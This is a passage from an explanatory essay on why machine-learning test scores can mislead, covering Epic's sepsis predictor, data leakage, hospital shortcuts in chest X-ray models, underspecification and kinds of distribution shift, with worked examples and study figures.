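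The AUROCs also leave out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 10% of septic encounters at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

### Easy negatives

AUROC depends heavily on who the patients without sepsis are. Someone who comes to the emergency department with a sprained ankle and goes home three hours later is an easy negative, because almost any model will give that person a low score. Suppose that a share $w$ of the patients without sepsis are easy in this sense and the rest are hard. If $A_{\text{easy}}$ and $A_{\text{hard}}$ are the AUROCs from comparing the septic patients with each group separately, the overall figure is

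$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{easy}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{hard}}$$

In a hypothetical hospital ward, 100 patients have sepsis and 900 don't but are hard to distinguish from those who do. The model has an AUROC of 0.75. It flags 60 of the septic patients and 180 of the others, so its PPV is 25%. Adding 2,100 people who visited the emergency department with minor complaints makes 70% of the non-septic patients easy to classify. The model flags none of the added people and ranks septic patients above them 98% of the time, so the AUROC rises to 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.91. Specificity rises from 80% to 94%. But staff still receive alerts about the same 240 patients, and the PPV is still 25%.

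The Mass General Brigham data are similar. Dutta and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department, and 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from there. Only 0.3% of the patients sent home met the Sepsis-3 definition, and this group made up about 70% of the negatives. Under that definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUPRC hardly differed, at 0.24 overall and 0.26 among admitted patients.

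Neither AUROC is wrong. The 0.89 is relevant to a hospital that wants to screen everyone who arrives, but a doctor looking after patients already admitted from the emergency department should expect something closer to 0.75.

Easy negatives also help explain why version 1 seemed to improve. When Wong and colleagues ran the old model in the background at the four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, although Epic had not improved it. The 2021 study had covered only hospitalised patients, but the new study also included people seen only in the emergency department. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

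Other things had also changed, including the definition of sepsis and the exclusion of some early cases. Wong and colleagues also suggest that sepsis is easier to detect when it begins before a patient reaches hospital than when it develops during a stay, and sites with more cases that began before arrival had higher AUROCs. The published figures don't separate these effects, but the effects together are a good reason not to treat the difference between version 1's 0.63 in 2021 and version 2's 0.92 in 2026 as progress.

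### What version 2 does better

In a fairer comparison, on the same patients, version 2 still outperformed version 1 at all four health systems, at every threshold and on every measure that Wong and colleagues used. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2. With version 2, staff would therefore have faced far fewer false alarms for the same number of detected cases.

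Version 2 introduced a new algorithm, a new definition of sepsis and local training all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change produced the gain. The test also used Sepsis-3 as its outcome, which favours the model trained on that definition.

Wong and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas version 1's had dropped to the level of guessing in the similar test at Michigan. At Mass General Brigham, removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but removing those from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. Both results are limited because Sepsis-3 counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, which excludes patients whose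 sepsis nobody ever recognised.

After Patel and colleagues published their meta-analysis, Epic replied that the analysis mostly covered first-generation models and that independent researchers had since validated the current sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. This is a fair point about the pooled 0.65, which describes only version 1. But by Epic's own figures, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

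### One result per stay or one every 15 minutes

Most of the AUROCs cited so far use encounter-level scoring, which reduces each hospital stay to one result, usually based on the patient's highest score before sepsis began. But staff see a score that updates every 15 minutes and can trigger an alert at any update. Prediction-level scoring judges each score separately, by whether sepsis follows within a set period.

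Wong and colleagues evaluated the model both by encounter and by individual prediction. When they checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the prediction-level AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86, not much below the encounter-level figures. But the positive predictive value was only 2% to 4%. Between 24 and 69 scores crossed the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

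*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall in AUROC. The study tested version 2 of the predictor, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts hospitals near Boston. When results were evaluated per prediction instead of per stay, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

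Tuttle and colleagues argue that encounter-level scoring overstates a model's accuracy because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle's team had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they had used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were usually short (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for septic patients), which left little time for a false alarm.

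The method may also explain why their prediction-level AUROC was so much lower than Wong's. They calculated it separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, which compares patients at the same stage of their stay. A model therefore can't score higher just by assigning more risk early in the stay, when sepsis usually starts. Prediction-level results also depend on how far ahead the researchers look, and Tuttle and colleagues don't regard either approach as complete.

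Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have been correct. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which used Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals, found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective warning system when staff have limited capacity to respond.

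Even a correct alert may come too late to change much. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2's median warning came 1.9 hours before patients met that definition at Emory and 4.2 hours before at MetroHealth, the two health systems where it had its highest AUROCs.

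## How can a test score be high for the wrong reasons?

Three faults commonly make a test score misleadingly high, even before anyone moves the system to a new setting. Leakage makes the score wrong even for the validation setting. For example, counting predictions a sepsis model made after an antibiotic order can inflate its score at any hospital, including the one that supplied its development data. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the outcome in the development data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Underspecification means that many different models fit the development data and pass the hold-out test equally well, so chance decides which one the developer gets. With shortcuts and underspecification, the score can be correct for the validation setting but a poor guide to any other.

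### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the cases they built it from |
| Shared preprocessing | They fill in missing values, or add copies of rare cases, before separating the test cases |
| Shared feature selection | They choose predictors by looking at all the cases, including the test cases |
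| Duplicates | The same record appears in both portions |
| Illegitimate predictors | A predictor stands in for the outcome, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model for high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The training data include events later than the test cases |
| Dependent cases | Different images of one patient appear in both portions |
| Biased test sample | Researchers test on unrepresentative cases, for example by leaving out borderline autism, which is the hardest to diagnose |

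A random split prevents only the first of these. It can even cause temporal leakage and dependent cases, because it puts events from the same year and records from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Tests of recommenders often have temporal leakage too.

Unlike earlier writers, Kapoor and Narayanan count a biased test sample as leakage, because it also inflates the score. The label fits awkwardly, since no information about the answers reaches the model. Researchers who use such a sample measure accuracy in one population and make a claim about another.

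Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers with leakage across 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a representative sample. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers. The totals are also probably too low, since most reviewers read only the articles, not the code. Leakage occurs in prominent work too. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leak.

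### Civil-war prediction without the leak

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed studies that predict civil war from facts such as a country's income and form of government to see how much leakage affects results. They found 12 recent papers with a proper test and public code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four to report that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

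Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) compared a random forest with three older logistic regressions by Fearon and Laitin, Collier and Hoeffler, and Hegre and Sambanis. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint gives the AUROCs before and after the correction.

| Model | Published | Rerun with the leak | Rerun without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
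| Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The leak came from how the team filled in missing values. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values there at all. To estimate them, the team ran an algorithm that looks for patterns across the data on the training and test data together, including the outcome column. When a country in the test data had a civil war, the algorithm could therefore fill its blanks with numbers typical of wars in the training data. The random forest then predicted war using numbers that already depended on whether a war had occurred.

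One predictor, farm exports as a share of a country's economy, shows the effect. In the original training data, its values for war and peace overlapped a great deal, but the values that the algorithm had filled in didn't overlap at all. Most of the filled-in peace values fell within a narrow band. A random forest can isolate such a band with its decision trees, but a logistic regression can't, because it has one weight per predictor and its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the predictor increases.

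Kapoor and Narayanan also reproduced the fault with simulated data. They generated 1,000 war cases and 1,000 peace cases with one predictor that averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases. No valid method can classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted some values and filled them in by the faulty method. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting data should make prediction harder.

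The corrected 0.64 is a poor estimate of how predictable civil war is, because hardly any real values remain in that test set. Wang (2019) allows a better comparison, with only 17% of values missing. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leak, the best complex model's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.82, while the best logistic regression's rose from 0.80 to 0.81. When they trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, the logistic regression scored higher, 0.80 to 0.77.

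A third paper, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), included predictors that directly recorded whether a war was under way. Its best models were 99.0% accurate. Without those predictors, one of them, AdaBoost, was 97.4% accurate, slightly below the 97.5% accuracy of a rule that simply repeats last year's outcome.

Nobody could have found these errors by reading the articles. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and predictors. Answering them would have exposed all four leaks, but a reader can't check the answers without the code.

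### How an X-ray model can use the hospital

Even after every leak is removed, a model can predict well by the wrong means. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana. They trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia. They assigned each NIH and Mount Sinai patient to either training or testing, so no model was tested on a patient it had trained on. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

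| Training data | AUROC on held-out images from the same source | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 at Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 at Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana |

Scores fell by 0.055 and 0.085 when models trained on one hospital system were tested on the other. These models' smaller drops at Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The combined model had by far the highest internal score and largest drop.

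The combined model's AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed held-out images is odd, because it scored only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. Those two scores are about the same as those of the models trained on each system separately.

This happens because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In a mixed test set, most of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC therefore contain a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH. The published results imply roughly the following shares of each type of pair. The last column describes a trivial model that ranks all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images, regardless of what the lungs show.

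| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Share of pairs | Trivial model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 74% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 50% (ties) |
| NIH | NIH | 6% | 50% (ties) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0% |

Adding these up gives the trivial model an AUROC of 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. By the same arithmetic, given its AUROCs within each system, the neural network must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall, the same share that sorting by hospital alone achieves.

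Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% confidence. Differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

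Restricting a model to one hospital may not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of portable X-rays, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the type of scanner carried some information about the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only after going through images by hand.

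The pneumonia models may not have identified the hospital, even though it was possible to do so. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labelling software counted pneumonia more liberally. To isolate the effect of identifying the hospital, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

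| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model's internal score rose as the rates diverged. A developer choosing by internal score would have picked the model with an AUROC of 0.899, which did worst at Indiana. The decline at Indiana is less certain than the rise in internal scores because it rests on only 39 cases, but the gap between internal and Indiana scores was statistically significant in every unbalanced set and absent in the balanced one.

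### Why ordinary training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss on the training data, and any signal that lowers the loss is useful for that purpose. Zech and colleagues used cross-entropy, which charges a prediction $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If 5% of patients have pneumonia and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, its average loss is

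$$-0.05\ln 0.05 - 0.95\ln 0.95 \approx 0.199$$

If the rates are 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other, a model that gives each patient their hospital's rate has an average loss of about 0.165. This is a sixth lower than if it gave every patient the average rate of 5%, even though the model uses no medical information. If the two rates were equal, knowing the hospital would not lower the loss.

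The hospital signal is also easier to learn than the disease because it covers most of the image, whereas pneumonia may be a faint shadow in one part of a lung. Zech and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, as is common with networks first trained on everyday photographs. They suspect that losing fine detail makes a model rely more on cues like the hospital signal.

A hold-out test can't penalize this shortcut. The held-out images have the same tokens, scanners and pneumonia rates as the training images, so the shortcut improves predictions on them too.

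Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut they know about. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to avoid using the direction the X-ray passed through the patient. This model did better at outside hospitals than one with ordinary training. The method requires someone to identify the signal first, so it would not have protected against an unnoticed difference in image compression.

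### Equal scores and different models

In the pneumonia data, a model that did not use information about the hospital would have scored worse in the internal test, so training favoured the shortcut. Sometimes training does not favour one signal over another. Suppose two signals, A and B, always agree in the development data. A model that uses A, one that uses B and one that averages them will make identical predictions on every available case. If A and B disagree in a new hospital, the three models' predictions will differ there, and no one could have used the original data to choose between them.

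In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong hold-out scores. Two such models $f_1$ and $f_2$ have $R_P(f_1) \approx R_P(f_2)$, but $R_Q(f_1)$ and $R_Q(f_2)$ may be far apart. Collecting more held-out cases from $P$ measures the two nearly equal values of $R_P$ more precisely, but doesn't help a developer choose between the models.

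Which model training produces can depend on something as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In the 2020 preprint of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They then tested the classifiers on pixelated photographs. This was a stress test, which deliberately changes the inputs in some way that might matter in use.

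| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. On the pixelated photographs, a model one standard deviation above the average was right 22.1% of the time, and a model one standard deviation below it was right 17.3% of the time.

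But most of the drop in accuracy in this experiment was common to all 50 models. Accuracy fell by 56 points on average, and even a favourable random seed would have recovered only a few of them. Underspecification explains the differences between the models but not the overall drop. It matters most when a developer validates one model and assumes that a retrained copy with the same hold-out score will behave the same way. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* warns that behaviour in use can vary even between training runs.

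A stress test can reveal differences between models that a hold-out test can't, if the developer has guessed which changes will matter. For example, a model chosen for its accuracy on pixelated photographs might be no better than the others on photographs taken in fog.

### Do outside test sets reveal shortcuts?

Testing on data from elsewhere exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, as it did at Indiana. Some shortcuts work in many places. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A network may learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It would then score well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs, but miss the untreated patients whom a doctor most needs to find.

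In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether questions from a different dataset ("out-of-distribution" questions) reveal a language model's reliance on shortcuts. The models answered each question by picking out words from a passage. All had been trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions, and were known to use shortcuts such as choosing an answer close to words that also appear in the question.

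The researchers measured how heavily each model relied on five shortcuts. For each shortcut, they split held-out SQuAD questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and recorded how far each model's accuracy dropped on the second group. They then ranked the models by this reliance and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on five outside datasets, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

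Model rankings on the ordinary SQuAD test agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking (0.70). Agreement was somewhat higher for three outside datasets, NewsQA (0.75), AdversarialQA (0.76) and TriviaQA (at least 0.81), but far lower for the other two, SearchQA (0.25) and NaturalQuestions (0.09). Even when overall agreement was good, the top-scoring model could be a bad choice. Picking the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean picking one that depended on shortcuts 23% more.

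Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, and testing a model on an outside dataset can't reveal that it relies on a shortcut that also works there. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each outside dataset, and these models learned shortcuts that also work on SQuAD. On questions where the shortcuts failed, the SQuAD-trained model lost 3.2% of its accuracy, while the TriviaQA model lost 15.3% and the SearchQA model lost 16.2%.

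Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was both one of the worst datasets to train on and the best for detecting shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the two poor tests were poor because of their unusual formatting. SearchQA passages, for instance, contain markers between sections, so a test may measure how well a model handles those markers. The comparison also favours the ordinary test somewhat, since it uses the same SQuAD questions as the measure of shortcut reliance. The study covers only shortcuts that were already known.

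### Shortcuts in large vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that even models trained on enormous and varied collections of images and text made errors by relying on coincidences. They tested 15 such models. A model might report rain because someone in the picture is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining.

Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. They kept those where both the model and human reviewers identified a misleading feature as the cause of the error. They then generated new images with and without that feature, and kept a question only if at least one of three models scored 30 percentage points lower on the images with the feature. This left 124 questions, each with a different shortcut.

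OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly but only 29.0% of the 124 selected questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This comparison exaggerates the weakness, because those questions were chosen after a related model had answered them incorrectly. o3 was right 50.0% of the time on newly generated images with the same misleading features. That figure is fairer but still affected by selection, since the filter kept only features that had led some model to a wrong answer.

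The study therefore shows that these models use shortcuts, but not how often they do. Only about 1% of GPT-4o's original errors remained after the filtering, which was strict enough to discard many real cases. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the 124 questions from 16% to only 42%, about the level of guessing. Further training worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than a list of features to avoid. But its overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues infer that some of the model's ordinary accuracy had come from shortcuts, which usually give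 the right answer. For example, most people holding umbrellas are standing in the rain.

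## What changes between the test and the place of use?

A shortcut can work for years in one hospital and fail in another because the hospitals' data differ. Any difference between the data used to test a system and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Identifying the kind of shift matters because a remedy for one kind may not work for another.

### Four kinds of shift

There are two ways to factor the source distribution $P$ of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$:

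$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The first version starts with how common each kind of person is, then gives the chance of the outcome for each kind. The second starts with how common the outcome is, then describes the people who have it and the people who don't.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A shop attracts a different mix of customers |
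| Prevalence | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A test moves from a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease to one where 1% do |
| Conditional | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Sometimes $P(X)$ | People with the same job and education earn less in Puerto Rico than in California |
| Measurement | How staff record $X$ or $Y$ | Sometimes the people themselves | Nurses photograph patients' eyes in poorer light |

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a covariate shift at a large American online retailer that used a model to identify customers likely to leave. The model did much worse on customers who joined after a marketing campaign. Analysis showed two kinds of shift, including a change in the mix of customers.

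Under a pure covariate shift, a model that had learned $P(Y \mid X)$ perfectly would still give everyone the correct risk. But it could make more errors, because the new customers might be harder to predict. If someone has a 50% chance of leaving, no model with the same inputs can do better than guessing. Real models are imperfect and tend to be worst on the kinds of people who were rare in their training data.

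The categories also overlap. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the outcome for a person with inputs $x$:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} \times \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)}$$

A prevalence shift changes only the first fraction on the right, so it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. This makes it an unusually simple case of conditional shift. Other conditional shifts can raise the risk for some people and lower it for others. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) consider almost all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of covariate, prevalence and conditional changes.

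### Prevalence and false alarms

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people.

| | 10% have the outcome | 1% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 8 |
| People without the outcome | 900 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| PPV | 80/170 = 47% | 8/107 = 7.5% |

At 10% prevalence, there is roughly one false alarm for each correct one. At 1%, there are about twelve. For any prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the calculation is

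$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

A pure prevalence shift does not change AUROC, because AUROC compares people who have the outcome with people who don't, and both groups look the same as before. If AUROC changes by more than chance would explain, something besides prevalence must differ. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had a lower AUROC at hospitals where sepsis was more common, but the higher rate alone can't have caused the difference.

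A pure prevalence shift is easy to correct. The odds of having the outcome are 1 to 9 at 10% prevalence and 1 to 99 at 1%, eleven times lower, so dividing every patient's predicted odds by eleven gives the right risks for the new clinic. A flagged patient's odds of 8 to 9 become 8 to 99, a risk of 7.5%. In a logistic regression, this changes only the intercept, the constant in the formula. The correction requires no new patient records if a disease registry can supply the local prevalence.

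### Why prevalence rarely changes alone

The correction relies on sensitivity and specificity staying constant. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen argue in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) that this is unlikely for predictions of future disease, because whatever makes a disease more common usually also changes who gets it.

The gene variant APOE ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In a simplified model, people develop the disease if they have certain factors that every case requires, plus either the variant or another cause, such as one related to smoking. Sensitivity is the share of people with Alzheimer's who carry the variant. If smoking became more common, more people without the variant would develop the disease, so prevalence would rise and sensitivity would fall.

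Sadatsafavi and colleagues start with a population in which 25% of people carry the variant, 15% have an alternative cause and 30% have the further factors. The prevalence is 10.9%, the sensitivity is 69% and 30% of carriers develop the disease. Doubling the share with an alternative cause would raise the prevalence to 14.3% and lower the sensitivity to 53%. Carriers would still have a 30% risk, but the standard correction would wrongly raise their predicted risk to 37%.

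More often, several causes probably change together. In another population that Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider, the variant, the alternative causes and the further factors are all more common, and prevalence is 17.6%. The true risk for carriers is 40%. The original prediction is 30%, and the standard correction gives 43%. Their own method, which assumes the odds of each cause rose by the same factor, gives 38%.

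No method was always best in the study's simulations. The study's own method did best when the causes rose together, as it assumes. The study is theoretical and uses invented figures for every cause except the gene variant, but it explains why correcting for prevalence usually helps and sometimes makes predictions worse. A hospital can find out whether the correction helped only by comparing the corrected risks with its own patients' outcomes.

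### When hospitals measure patients differently

Doctors tend to measure a patient more often when they are worried, so the number and timing of measurements can help predict death. But measurement patterns also depend on a hospital's routines. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether this information transfers, using models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care records.

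Pike trained three models on 7,762 patients from MIMIC, a single-hospital dataset used in many intensive care studies. The simplest relied mainly on each patient's latest readings. The second added trends and variability, and the third also included when and how often staff took measurements. Pike then tested all three on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals in the eICU dataset.

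| Information used | AUROC at the same hospital | AUROC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest readings | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Readings and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Readings, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved predictions everywhere. Measurement patterns improved them at the original hospital but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, and made predictions worse on average when Pike counted each hospital equally. Measurement patterns can't explain most of the lost accuracy, because every model's AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.06, including models that did not use them.

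The patterns were still informative at the other hospitals. Adding measurement patterns helped when Pike trained new models on some eICU hospitals and tested them on others. It also helped when Pike tested eICU models at the original hospital, even after cutting the training set to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals with varied routines matters more than the number of patients. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways that might also explain the result.

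Pike also randomly deleted measurements from the eICU records to imitate less frequent monitoring. When only a quarter of the measurements remained, the model that used measurement patterns did worse than the one that didn't. Retraining it on similarly thinned records restored its advantage but made it less accurate on complete records. Random deletion only roughly imitates a hospital that monitors patients less, because staff decide whom to measure partly by how ill patients seem.

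### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Different measurement conditions can also prevent a system from giving any answer. Google developed a deep-learning system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The nurses had usually emailed photographs to a specialist and waited one or two weeks for a reply, whereas the new system could answer much sooner.

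Google's system was designed to reject poor images, and nurses screening dozens of patients an hour often took photographs in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes when the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse recalled screening only ten patients in two hours.

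Rejecting an unclear photograph may be safer than guessing, but an accuracy score calculated only on accepted images leaves out the patients most affected by the change in conditions. If a system accepts 80% of patients' images and is right about 95% of those, only 76% of all patients get a correct answer.

Thai researchers also tested the system prospectively, giving results in real time. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 eligible patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. A commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, concluded that the data supported the system's robustness but left open important questions about its effect on care. This is compatible with what Beede and colleagues saw, because a system can read good photographs accurately in clinics that struggle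 to take them.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to identify which kind of shift caused it. Cai and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much of the fall comes from changes in the mix of inputs and how much from changes in how outcomes depend on them. The method requires some cases from the new setting with known outcomes, but fewer than training a new model would.

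Let $R_P(x)$ be the system's average loss on people with inputs $x$ in the source, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss on people with the same inputs in the target. If the two differ, the change in the mix of people can't be the reason. This comparison is possible only for inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both. They then write the total change in loss as

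$$
\begin{aligned}
R_Q(f) - R_P(f) ={}& \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]\big) \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X) - R_P(X)] \\
&+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the people in the source and 30% in the target, and group B makes up the rest. The shared distribution is half A and half B. The system's loss on group A is 0.1 in both settings. Its loss on group B is 0.3 in the source and 0.4 in the target.

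| Mix of people | Losses used | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Shared | Source | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Shared | Target | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Target | Target | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.31 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. The total increase of 0.17 therefore splits into 0.06, 0.05 and 0.06, and each part suggests a different remedy:

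- **Source mix to shared mix (0.06).** The target has more of the people whom the system already found difficult in the source. Developers can retrain it on the source data, giving extra weight to cases that resemble the target. This is called importance weighting.
- **Source losses to target losses (0.05).** The same inputs now go with different outcomes, so reweighting the old data won't help. Developers need outcomes from the target to train on, or a new input that accounts for the difference.
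- **Shared mix to target mix (0.06).** The system does badly on people who are common in the target but rare in the source. Developers should collect more examples of those people.

With real data, there are usually too many combinations of inputs to list in a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to predict, from the inputs alone, which setting each case came from. Cases that this model can't confidently assign to one setting are typical of both and receive the most weight in $S$.

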